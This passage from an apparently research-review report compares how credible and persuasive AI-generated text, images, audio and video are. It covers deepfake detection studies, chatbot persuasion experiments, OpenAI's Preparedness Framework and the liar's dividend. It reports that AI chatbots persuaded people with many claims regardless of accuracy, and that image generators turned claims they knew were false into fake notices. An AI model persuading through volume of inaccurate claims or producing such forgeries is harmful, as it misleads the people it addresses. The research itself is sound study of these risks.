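People's existing attitudes also make a large difference. In the same task, participants judged real leaked footage of Barack Obama hinting at a deal with Russia's president after the election. Half of the Republicans believed it was authentic, compared with 20 per cent of the Democrats. A medium can add little credibility when people have already decided what they want to be true. Existing attitudes may also be why the Irish fakes hurt Harris and not McDonald, although the two stories were different and one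 could have been better than the other.

The studies also asked people different questions, including whether Sanders really made a statement, whether they remembered a scandal, and how credible a story seemed. Someone who has just seen a story may say they remember the event because it now feels familiar.

The last difference between the studies is how much attention participants paid. Wittenberg and colleagues removed anyone who failed a test of whether they had watched and listened to a short clip, then showed the rest one message at a time. The Warren fakes were in a feed, where participants could read a headline in a few seconds but had to stop and watch to get the story from the video. Anyone who scrolled on before getting the story had less chance to be deceived by the video. This might have hidden some of the video's advantage, though nobody has shown that it did.

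These experiments suggest that people find a video without obvious flaws somewhat more credible than a written account of the same plausible event, perhaps by ten percentage points. There is much less evidence that video is more persuasive. The results therefore give developers some reason to be stricter with video because it could serve as false evidence, but very little reason to be stricter because it could change political opinions.

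PsyPost reports on an experiment in the United States and the Netherlands in which deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised the videos were fake.

### OpenAI's test of voice and text

In 2024, OpenAI formally rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as low for voice and just inside medium for text. Some of its outside testers, however, had got the model to repeat false information aloud and had worried that the information would be more persuasive as speech, especially if the model spoke with emotion.

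The *GPT-4o System Card* reports that the AI's articles and chatbots were not more persuasive overall than professional writers' articles. For voice, OpenAI measured changes in the hypothetical party preferences of participants from US states without a competitive Senate race. The AI's audio clips had 78 per cent of the effect of human audio clips, and spoken conversations with the AI had 65 per cent of the effect of conversations with a person.

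The effects of voice had nearly disappeared a week later, when OpenAI measured an effect of 0.8 per cent for the AI conversations and −0.72 per cent for the audio clips. The debriefing, in which participants heard arguments for the other side, can't have caused this because it came after the second survey.

OpenAI compared AI output in each medium with human work in the same medium, so its ratings don't show whether text persuades better than speech. If a human speaker is much more persuasive than a human writer, an AI voice with 78 per cent of the speaker's effect could still be more persuasive than an AI article that equals the writer's. To rank the two media, OpenAI would have had to give people the same arguments in both and ask them the same questions.

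Still, the text result alone made GPT-4o a medium-risk model under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. The framework then covered four risks: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category. A high rating would have prevented OpenAI from releasing GPT-4o until safeguards had brought the risk down.

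OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI instead handles persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and by investigating misuse. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

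OpenAI is changing the framework again, for unrelated reasons. In August 2026, it announced a rewrite after concerns about its models' hacking abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In September, it still linked to the 2025 version when it classified a new model in *Path to Astra*.

### Persuasion by text conversation

Since OpenAI made that change, the evidence that AI can persuade people in writing has become much stronger. Most of it comes from conversations, in which the AI can respond to what the other person says.

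Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared text chatbots with campaign videos. In August 2025 they asked Americans whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. A 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate arguing in favour raised support by 13.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated video. Talking to a chatbot raised it by 20.3 points on average across four models, and even the least persuasive model raised it more than the video did.

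The chatbots moved people by 13.6 points on the minimum wage, and a video moved them by 5.9. The video figure is weaker evidence because a technical fault left the video blank, so the researchers had to adapt a result from an earlier study.

The text chatbot was more persuasive than the video, but they differed in more than medium. A typical chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns and could respond to each person's objections, while the video was short and the same for everyone. The experiment shows that developers can't assume text is the safe option, but not that the same chatbot would be less persuasive with a voice and a face.

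Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, did more to separate the causes, using 18,978 conversations. In the political experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human trying to change their minds, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. They moved people by 8.3 percentage points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI moved people 4.6 points further.

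The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it said more. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, its advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. It also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups of humans and AIs in the first two studies, the average number of such claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect.

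The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number, and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many claims were inaccurate. The AI made dozens of ordinary written claims, none of which looked like proof of anything, whereas people who worry about harm from false evidence usually have one very convincing fake in mind.

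This finding might favour text over voice. At a normal speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply would take almost two minutes to hear, and most people would interrupt. But people may trust a voice more or pay it more attention, and Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) tested both text and audio, and in each, AI persuaded people more than a control conversation did. The audio group had only 24 people, all of whom could also read a transcript, so the study cannot show which medium is more persuasive.

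*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI had sizable effects on political behaviour as well as on attitudes. In the last experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised it by less than 7 pence. They also note earlier evidence that what changes attitudes may not change behaviour, so an opinion survey can be a poor guide to what people will do.

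*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compares the effect of switching to a chatbot with the effect of telling the chatbot to persuade. When shoppers used an ordinary search page that favoured sponsored products, about 22 per cent chose one. With a chatbot that only listed those products first, the share was 26.8 per cent, which was not a significant difference. Telling the chatbot to persuade people raised it to 61.2 per cent. This suggests that a limit on persuasion should take account of the AI's instructions as well as the format.

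The researchers warned shoppers that the chatbot would promote some products and labelled those products as sponsored. This didn't help much, as 55.5 per cent still chose one.

How worrying these effects are depends partly on how long they last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

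These results bear on OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk. Researchers can clearly measure persuasion, and an AI that beats world-champion debaters is new. However, an effect that mostly disappears within a year is hard to call irremediable. Even so, 1.9 points can decide a close election, and a campaign could have its chatbots talk to people the night before the vote, leaving no time for the effect to fade. Persuasion arguably deserves more formal attention than it got in 2025, particularly in long text conversations.

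### Attention and reach

In most of these experiments, the researchers choose what people see and pay them to look at it. This is a good way to measure how a message affects people who take it in, but it doesn't measure how many would have taken it in without being asked.

David Rand, who worked with Wittenberg on the experiments with videos and transcripts, suggests in MIT News' *Is watching believing?* that video may reach more people than text because it catches their attention as they scroll through a feed, even if it doesn't persuade each of them more. In the experiment with political advertisements, a transcript moved attitudes by 0.07 standard deviations compared with nothing, and a video moved them by about 0.15, roughly twice as much. If one in ten people who came across the transcript online read it, while three in ten watched the video, the video's average effect on everyone who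 scrolled past would be more than six times the transcript's, and most of the difference would come from attention. These shares are invented, but a threefold difference doesn't seem too large for a transcript.

According to MIT's *Analyzing pathways to persuasion*, Wittenberg later used the final part of her dissertation to investigate whether video's persuasive advantage comes from its ability to capture and hold attention.

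How long people watch also changes what affects them. In *An Image is Worth 40.38 Words*, Ciccarone (2025) recombined pictures and narration from real Fox News and MSNBC coverage of one immigration story. Some viewers got Republican-leaning pictures with Democratic-leaning narration, and others got the reverse or a matching pair. A computer voice read all the narration, and clips lasted either about 30 seconds or about two minutes.

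Republican-leaning images made people more fearful, angry and disgusted, and in the short clips they also made people less likely to donate to a charity for immigrants. The images didn't change views on immigration policy in clips of either length. The words did, but only in the two-minute clips. Someone who swipes away after a few seconds may therefore feel the emotion but miss the argument, and a survey covering only policy views would show no effect.

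Attention limits text conversations even more. The median political conversation in the first study by Hackenburg and colleagues took 14 minutes, and they accept that it would be hard to get people to talk that long outside a paid survey. They also point out that messages usually differ far more in how many people see them than in how much they affect each person. A chatbot that moves a willing participant by 13 points may have less total effect than a mediocre video with ten million views. But hundreds of millions of people already choose to talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, so a company with a popular chatbot doesn't need to win their attention first.

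An experiment can also make people more suspicious than usual. In the Irish study, about 14 per cent of participants guessed that its subject was misinformation, and a third wrongly called one of the true stories fake. On the other hand, participants saw the fake only once, from no particular source. Online, they might see the same clip several times from different accounts, or once from a trusted friend.

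Wittenberg and colleagues found that people were only 0.08 standard deviations more willing to share a video than its transcript. However, the study asked about sharing with a friend or colleague and did not observe actual sharing, and stated intentions are a poor substitute for data on what spreads. They recommend experiments on social media platforms. A developer who refuses to generate video because it spreads further may be right, but needs evidence from outside the laboratory to show it.

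## Experiments on realism and on telling real from fake

A transcript and a video of the same message differ in both medium and realism, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Experiments that compare more and less realistic versions in the same medium come closer to showing this, as do those in which people try to tell real items from fakes.

### Realistic pictures beside false headlines

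In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) showed 212 people in the United States 40 pictures with headlines. Twenty were images made with the AI generator Midjourney and posted to a Reddit community for such images, and the researchers wrote a matching false headline for each. The other 20 were real pictures with true headlines. The headlines covered animals, accidents, natural disasters and strange phenomena. The researchers avoided politics and health, where people's existing views might have outweighed any effect of the pictures.

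Participants first rated how realistic and how surprising each picture was, from 0 to 10. They then saw its headline and rated how much evidence the picture gave for it. After doing this for all 40 pictures, they rated how much they believed each headline. For false headlines, each extra point of realism went with 0.36 points more belief and each extra point of evidence strength with 0.29 points more, while surprise made no difference.

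On these figures, belief in a false headline would be about 2.6 points higher if its picture scored 8 on both ratings than if it scored 4 on both, a big gap given that average belief in the false headlines was 4.14. Each property raised belief when the other stayed the same, so a photorealistic picture that hardly supported its headline would still increase belief through its realism, but not much through its strength as evidence.

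However, Guo and colleagues relied on participants' own ratings of realism instead of randomly assigning people to see a crude or a polished version of each picture, so something else could have influenced both the rating and the belief. Someone who already thinks that catfish grow to the size of a car will probably find a picture of such a fish more realistic, and will also be readier to believe the headline, even if the quality of the picture has no effect. The headline couldn't have influenced the realism ratings, because participants gave them before they saw it. They rated evidence strength afterwards, so that figure is less reliable.

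Wegmann and colleagues did randomly assign people to more or less realistic versions of a video, although they used only one educational video about viruses. In their third study, 365 people watched either the genuine recording or a version with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. On a scale from 1 to 7, average credibility was 6.18 for the genuine recording and 5.64 for the version with both, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Neither the synthetic face nor the synthetic voice alone clearly lowered credibility. Every version used the same script, so the difference must have come from how the video looked and sounded.

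The gap of half a standard deviation between good and bad fake videos is larger than the roughly 0.27 by which genuine videos beat their transcripts in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the questions and scales differed, but it suggests that the quality of a fake video can matter as much as whether people see video or text. People also rated a genuine video lower, at 5.8 instead of 6.2, when it had a ghostly double image over it, though that flaw has nothing to do with whether the content is true. They may therefore have marked poor deepfakes down partly for their video quality.

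Realism seems to matter less once somebody has corrected the story. When Guo and colleagues told participants which headlines were false, belief in those headlines fell from 4.14 to 2.13, about as far for those with realistic pictures as for those with unrealistic ones. A week later, people remembered the corrections equally well for both. These results are encouraging for fakes that fact-checkers catch, but every participant read every correction within the same session, whereas many people who see a fake online never see it debunked.

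### Notices, receipts and screenshots

All the AI pictures in that experiment imitated photographs. People also rely on images of documents and screens, such as bank statements, exam results and chat screenshots. Image generators used to garble the writing in these, but the newest ones produce clean text and convincing layouts.

For *SYNCRED-BENCH*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 600 such images with OpenAI's GPT Image 2. For each image, they wrote a short claim by hand, for instance that an exam had been postponed, and picked a format. The images fell into six groups of 100: news layouts, official notices, pages from online platforms, records such as certificates and receipts, charts and dashboards, and exam materials. The researchers also specified how each image should seem to have reached the viewer, such as in a clean screenshot, a scan with shadows at the edges, a phone photo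 of a sheet of paper, or a cropped and blurry repost. Five of them then checked that the text was legible, that the format was right and that no obvious signs of AI remained.

Signs of handling show why photorealism is a poor guide here. An image of a notice on a wall can look exactly like a phone photo, but that only suggests that the notice exists. People believe what it claims because of the letterhead and tone, as with a forged bank letter, and a clean digital copy would have both. Lower image quality can even help a fake, because blur or a missing edge gives an innocent explanation for anything odd. AI models caught about 11 percentage points fewer of the fakes that looked like photos of a screen than of the clean ones, but they found imitation faxes easier to spot.

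Twenty university students judged a mix of 100 fake and 100 real images. They caught 60 per cent of the fakes but also called 36 per cent of the real images fake. The best commercial detector did much better than the students, catching 75 per cent of the full set of fakes and wrongly flagging fewer than 1 per cent of real images.

The students judged whether AI had made an image, not whether its claim was true, though AI-made notices can be accurate and real ones can contain lies. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested how credible ordinary users find the images, so the work shows that such forgeries are hard to spot but doesn't yet show how many people act on them.

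*False Claims, Credible Images* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) was a broader study. The researchers collected 1,000 false claims about real people, organisations, places and events, and requested images of each in ten formats, including a newspaper page, a television news frame, a phone alert, a textbook page and a chat record. Only one format was a documentary photograph. Four commercial generators made about 40,000 images. For each request, the researchers kept the image that conveyed the false claim most faithfully and looked most credible, so the final 10,000 are the generators' best output.

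Given plain requests, the generators produced an image that faithfully conveyed the false claim 56 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the generator. Two of them, GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2, classified every claim as false when asked, but still turned most of them into images. Ye and colleagues think this is because safeguards check what an image shows, not the claim it conveys. A fake phone alert ordering people to leave a town contains no blood, nudity or famous face, so a filter for those things will let it through.

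A limit on photorealism would miss it too. It makes little sense for a developer to refuse to write a false evacuation order but draw the same order as an alert on a phone screen. One remedy Ye and colleagues propose is to have the generator check the claim before drawing anything, as one might for a text request.

People don't trust every document, though. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested 136 people without forensic training on images of the kind found in small legal disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. Participants wrongly called 51 per cent of the real receipts fake, compared with 28 per cent of the real photos of defective products. They caught 71 per cent of the fake receipts, but much of that was due to suspicion rather than skill, since they also rejected half of the real ones. Tan and colleagues had told them to expect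 some AI images, and a busy shop assistant processing refunds might be much less suspicious.

### Political speeches with and without sound

Most detection experiments use only one medium. The main exception is *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024), which reports five experiments with 2,215 recruited participants.

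The first used 32 short speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Half were genuine. For the other half, a voice actor read an invented speech and software changed the politician's lips to match. The researchers randomly presented each speech as a transcript, an audio clip, a silent video or a video with sound, sometimes adding subtitles. Participants knew that half the speeches were fake and learned after each answer whether they were right.

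Participants told real from fake most accurately in video with sound, which might have been expected to fool the most people. They were right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for audio, 64 per cent for silent video and 57 per cent for transcripts.

This is probably because each channel gave people another chance to notice a mistake. Someone with only a transcript has to judge whether Biden would say such a thing, which is a weak clue because politicians say surprising things and forgers write plausible ones. A recording also lets people judge whether the voice sounds like his, and a video lets them check whether his mouth moves properly. But a channel helps only if it differs between real and fake speeches, so hearing a perfect imitation of Biden's voice would not help people tell whether he had really spoken.

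The later experiments support this explanation. In the second, 302 participants recognised 83 per cent of the fake videos that used an actor's voice, but only 72 per cent of those that used a synthetic voice trained on the presidents' speech. The third, with 1,006 participants, compared the media again, using synthetic voices for all the fakes.

| What participants got | Accuracy when an actor voiced the fakes | Accuracy when the fakes had synthetic voices |
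| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript | 57% | 58% |
| Audio | 81% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% |

The advantage of audio over a transcript shrank from 24 percentage points to 7. The voices may not explain the whole drop, because people in the later experiment got no feedback and didn't know how many fakes to expect. But accuracy on transcripts hardly changed, so the change in procedure probably didn't make the task much harder in general.

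Convincing video can also make a fake voice more believable. In the fourth experiment, participants heard genuine speeches in either the politician's own voice or an actor's. They identified the actor about 85 per cent of the time from sound alone, but only about 75 per cent of the time when they also saw the genuine footage. They got better at recognising the politician's real voice by about the same amount, so their total accuracy stayed at 80 per cent. The footage had made them more trusting of both voices. That does no harm when most recordings are genuine, but it would help somebody with a good video generator and a mediocre voice clone to deceive people.

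All these participants knew they were looking for fakes. In the fifth experiment, Groh and colleagues showed 200 people the same kinds of speeches and asked only what came to mind. People voiced suspicion about 32 per cent of the fake videos with sound, 13 per cent of the fake audio clips and 7 per cent of the fake transcripts. So people voiced no suspicion about two thirds of the fake videos, even though most viewers could spot such videos when asked to look.

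Text was therefore the safest medium for a forger mainly worried about getting caught. This undermines the idea that people are naturally wary of words and defenceless against video. That doesn't make text the most harmful medium, though, because someone who reads a made-up quotation without questioning it may also not care much about it, and a quotation from an unknown source is weak evidence anyway.

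The third experiment also tested whether people become warier when fakes are more common, by making 20 per cent of the speeches fake for some participants and 80 per cent for others. Participants in the second group were slightly less likely to call a speech fake, though they had reason to be more suspicious. They were about seven points more accurate on real speeches and six points less accurate on fakes. This is some evidence that viewers don't adjust as fakes spread, which would strengthen the case for stricter limits on video. However, these viewers saw only 20 speeches and got no feedback.

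### Detection across media and with newer fakes

Groh and colleagues used only one kind of speech and a few kinds of software. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis later published as *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, combines results from 56 papers, with 86,155 participants in total. The table gives its estimate and uncertainty range for each medium.

| Medium | Average accuracy | Range |
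| --- | --- | --- |
| Audio | 62% | 38–83% |
| Video | 57% | 48–67% |
| Still images | 53% | 42–65% |
| Text | 52% | 37–66% |

Text comes last, as it did with the political speeches. But every range includes 50 per cent, which is what guessing would give, and the ranges overlap so much that the order could easily be due to chance. These figures can't justify different limits for audio and images. For still pictures of faces, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, combined 36 studies with 13,197 participants and found 56.1 per cent accuracy. That is reliably better than guessing, but not by enough to protect people.

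Detection rates also vary widely within a medium, which such averages don't show. In the study of legal evidence, people caught 93 per cent of the images generated by Qwen-Image-Plus and 48.5 per cent of those generated by Gemini-3-Pro-Image. That gap is over four times the gap between the best and worst media in the meta-analysis.

Tan and colleagues describe the 48.5 per cent as indistinguishable from chance. This is a little too pessimistic, because the same participants called only 36 per cent of the real photos fake, so they were still more likely to call a Gemini image fake than a real photo. Suppose a photo is equally likely to be real or fake, and one of these participants says it is real. The chance that it is real rises to 90 per cent if the fakes come from Qwen, but only to about 55 per cent if they come from Gemini.

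Results for video vary similarly. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, had 87 people judge 36 clips. Participants recognised as fake 79 per cent of the clips that AI had animated from a still image, but only 43 per cent of those it had made from a written prompt. They also called 36 per cent of the real footage fake. The study used three AI tools as well as three methods, so the tools, rather than the methods, may explain the difference.

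In *Sure Enough to Share?*, the study with clips from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, 973 Americans correctly identified clips as AI or human-made 62.5 per cent of the time, and were almost equally accurate on both kinds. The researchers had removed the sound, which might have given some of the fakes away or made others more convincing. People were poor judges of their own skill. The least accurate quarter got 45 per cent right but were 62 per cent sure of their answers on average. Overconfident participants also said they were more willing to share the clips, though this is only a correlation.

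The results for voices have changed the most. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which listeners spotted about 73 per cent of fake speech. It also describes a 2025 study of newer clones by Barrington and colleagues, in which people thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80 per cent of the time, and were right about whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60 per cent of the time. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) concludes that synthetic speech can now pass for a particular person, not just for a human being. This matters for fraud, because a fraudster who clones a relative's voice needs it to pass for that relative.

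Listeners did even worse in two smaller studies. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 listeners to mark the parts of a recording that they thought were synthetic, and they detected fully synthetic speech less often than chance would predict. They rated its sound quality differently from that of real speech, so they seem to have heard a difference without realising what it meant. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which used 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, average accuracy was also below chance. People listened for hesitations, pauses and emotion, all of which current systems can imitate, and they often mistook human callers for machines.

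In the pooled studies up to 2024, people were best at telling real from fake in audio, but audio may now be among the hardest media to judge. A developer that had relaxed its rules for voice because listeners could spot the fakes would have had to reverse that decision within about two years.

Some recent results are more encouraging. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 people averaged 85 per cent accuracy at telling real portraits from ones made by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports accuracy by model for the same data, with 80 per cent for the ChatGPT-4o images and 89 per cent for those from Imagen 3. But in Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people averaged only 54 per cent when shown Midjourney images and real photographs.

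Differences in how the studies selected their examples probably explain much of this disagreement. Pavão deliberately chose difficult images. Somebody who wants to deceive people can also make 50 pictures and post the best one, so results for hand-picked fakes are a better guide to deliberate deception. Results for typical output better show what people will notice in ordinary use.

A forger can also alter real footage. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people judged video clips as real or fake with 75 per cent accuracy, but they found subtle changes to part of a clip harder to spot than an obvious change of style. A rule that covers only wholly synthetic video would miss these partial fakes.

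These studies give no good reason to be lenient with any medium on the grounds that people will recognize fakes. They also don't show which medium does the most damage when people are fooled, because an accuracy score counts every mistake equally, however harmful.

### When politicians call real evidence fake

People who can't tell real from fake may also reject what is real, and a politician can exploit this by calling true reports fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested how well this works in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans.

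The experiments used real scandals in which four politicians had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. In two of the experiments, participants either watched the remarks on video or read a transcript. Some then saw a statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation or the video a deepfake. In one version of the statement, the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and in the other, the politician blamed political opponents. The remaining participants saw no response. Everyone then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

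When participants read a transcript, the false claim raised support by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations. In the first experiment, the share who said they would not support the politician fell from 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. When participants watched a video, three of the four comparisons found no clear gain. In the fourth, from November 2022, just after the midterm elections, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

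Falsely calling real evidence fake worked against text but mostly failed against video, even though deepfakes are the main reason people worry about this "liar's dividend". The obvious explanation is that viewers still thought video was hard to fake.

The wording of the denials may also have contributed. With a transcript, the politician only had to deny the story, but with a video the politician had to claim that somebody had gone to the trouble of making a deepfake. Schiff and colleagues recognise that the deepfake claim may be harder to believe whatever the medium.

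Doubt about the evidence also doesn't fully explain the rise in support for the politician. Even when support rose, the false claims did not consistently make people less likely to believe the scandal. Some voters may have liked the politician's defiance or wanted an excuse to stay loyal. If so, making recordings easier to verify wouldn't remove that part of the benefit of lying. The false claims also didn't reduce trust in the media.

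A more recent experiment at the University of Würzburg had a less reassuring result for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*) showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech. They asked participants to imagine that the clip had appeared on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or called the clip a deepfake.

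People who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership ability at 4.4 or 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 7, depending on the politician, while those who read the apology gave both politicians 3.0. Those who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think that somebody had manipulated the genuine video, by about one point on another seven-point scale.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Grohmann and colleagues had no group that saw the clip without any response, so their result could mean that the lie helped, that the apology hurt, or both. Apologising for a drunken speech means admitting to it, which is bound to look bad. In Grohmann and colleagues' analysis, only about a sixth of the gap in leadership ratings came from people thinking the video was manipulated. Schiff and colleagues compared the lie with silence after a video, which is a harder test for the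 lie to pass.

Even so, the German participants were surprisingly unsure about the video. After watching genuine footage of one politician and reading an apology that looked like a confession, they rated the footage 4.1 on average for manipulation, where 4 meant "undecided". They had little reason to know the politicians or the incident, whereas the American participants found half of the videos somewhat familiar, which may have made those videos easier to believe.

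Schiff and colleagues collected their video data in 2021 and 2022, and the Würzburg experiment took place in early 2024, before most people had seen what current video generators can do. Between the two American experiments with video, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 per cent to 8. If people were reluctant to believe false denials of videos because they thought video was hard to fake, that reluctance has probably weakened since.

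Realistic fakes could still damage trust in video more than trust in text, since politicians can already deny written reports with some success. But this is a weak reason to refuse particular requests, because a false denial works if viewers know that convincing fakes are possible, and they can learn that from a harmless clip of a dancing cat. A developer that refuses to make any fake video of bribery will still make such denials more plausible if it advertises how real its other videos look.

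Proof that a recording is genuine would help more. Tan and colleagues recommend that courts combine trained human reviewers, screening by AI models and provenance records, which are data attached to a file that show its origin and any edits.

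## Studies of harm that does not depend on deception

A record of a file's origin can tell viewers that a clip is fake, but that prevents harm only if the harm comes from deceiving them. If realism were dangerous only because people believe what looks real, a photorealistic fake that everyone recognised as fake would do no more damage than a cartoon. Studies of politicians' reputations, judgements of guilt, intimate images and chatbots test this idea only partly, because few of them included a cartoon or a written version for comparison.

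### Politicians' reputations

*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands, who answered three surveys within a week. Some participants watched a genuine political speech and others a deepfake. In the American deepfake, the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who broke into the US Capitol. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, seemed to give an extreme speech against immigrants.

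According to PsyPost, participants in both countries found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, but still thought worse of the politicians after watching. Supporters' opinions fell the most, mainly because opponents' ratings were already very low. Americans who saw the deepfake twice thought even worse of Pelosi, though they didn't find it more believable the second time.

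Although the video's average believability score was low, a minority who believed it could have caused much of the fall in the politicians' average ratings. The fact-checks in the experiment are better evidence of harm without belief. Some participants read a point-by-point correction straight after the video, which made them believe it even less but did not restore the politician's reputation. If the damage had come only from belief, it should have shrunk as belief did.

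The damage had largely faded by the end of the week, and the Pelosi video didn't make Americans more sympathetic to the riot. The videos had small visual glitches and used voice actors, so Hameleers and colleagues couldn't test whether a flawless fake does more damage than a clumsy one when viewers know both are fake.

*Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024), an earlier experiment with 1,187 people in the same two countries, compared deepfakes of a prominent Democrat saying something plausible or something implausible. Participants found the plausible version much more credible, but the implausible version did more harm to the politician's standing. The paper concludes that a deepfake doesn't have to be credible to damage a politician.

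A simpler explanation, though, is that outrageous words do more damage to anyone who believes them. Suppose 40 per cent of viewers believe the plausible fake and lower their rating of the politician by one point each, while 15 per cent believe the outrageous one and lower it by four. The average rating falls by 0.4 points in the first case and 0.6 in the second, even if people who see through the fakes don't change their minds.

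Neither experiment shows that the damage requires video. *You Won't Believe What They Just Said!* reports a Dutch experiment with 1,244 people in which a political deepfake was no more persuasive than disinformation in text. A made-up written quotation may also lower a politician's standing, even if readers half disbelieve it.

### Confessions and accusations with a warning

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested a scene much like the invented bribe scene. In their first two experiments, Americans watched a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admits taking a bribe. Some saw a genuine recording of an actor, and others saw a deepfake in which software had replaced the actor's face. A control group saw the genuine recording with slot machine noise covering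 the incriminating words.

Before watching the video, some participants read a warning that it was a deepfake, and some read only that deepfakes exist. A third experiment, in the UK, used an AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing that she had eaten meat. For the second and third experiments, the table shows the share of participants who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

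| Video | No warning | General warning | Warning about this video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official, deepfake | 86% | 63% | 47% |
| Official, genuine recording | 90% | 82% | 66% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 88% | not tested | 56% |
| Influencer, genuine recording | 83% | not tested | 79% |

In the control group, the share was 10 per cent. The official's average guilt rating, on a scale from −3 to 3, was 2.14 after the deepfake without a warning, 0.62 after the deepfake with the specific warning, and −0.29 in the control group. The warning removed a little over 60 per cent of the deepfake's effect. If a label reduced the chance that a misuse works by the same proportion, the expected harm of the bribe video in the opening example would fall from 2.10 to about 0.79, roughly the same as for the unlabelled paragraph. This assumes the label stays on the video wherever people share it.

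Some of the remaining effect may still come from belief. Clark and Lewandowsky found that about half of the participants who had seen a warning about the video and agreed it was fake still judged the person guilty because of the video. But this group seems to include people who answered only "maybe" when asked whether the video was a deepfake. They could consistently think that the video might be fake and that the person might be guilty.

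The official was also fictional. Participants knew nothing about him from outside the experiment, so they may have treated the video as part of a story, much as viewers of a crime film accept that a character is guilty although they know an actor is playing him. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule out this kind of explanation.

Genuine recordings shown with the same warning, which was false in their case, provide some evidence about the effect of realism. In the second and third experiments combined, 74 per cent of participants who saw these recordings still judged the person guilty because of them, compared with 52 per cent for deepfakes with the warning. The scripts were identical, so the difference probably comes from how authentic the videos looked. In the third experiment, 24 of the 30 people who recognised the deepfake after a warning pointed to something in the video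 itself, such as a visual flaw, and only six mentioned the warning. People seem to check a label against what they see, so labels may become less effective as fakes improve.

A larger study had similar results for an accusation. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), two groups of 1,250 people in the UK read about a fictional hit-and-run. Most of them then watched an AI-generated podcast clip in which a woman says she saw a local politician at the wheel. Participants who had read that the clip was probably a deepfake suspected the politician less than those without a warning, but still more than a control group that had only read about the crash.

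In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the woman had convictions for fraud. This information and the warning together only halved the clip's effect, compared with introducing her as a respected doctor and giving no warning. Spearing and colleagues suggest that participants kept relying on the accusation because nothing else explained who had been driving. That would also apply to a written accusation, but the control group didn't read one, so the experiment doesn't show whether the clip had more effect than text would have.

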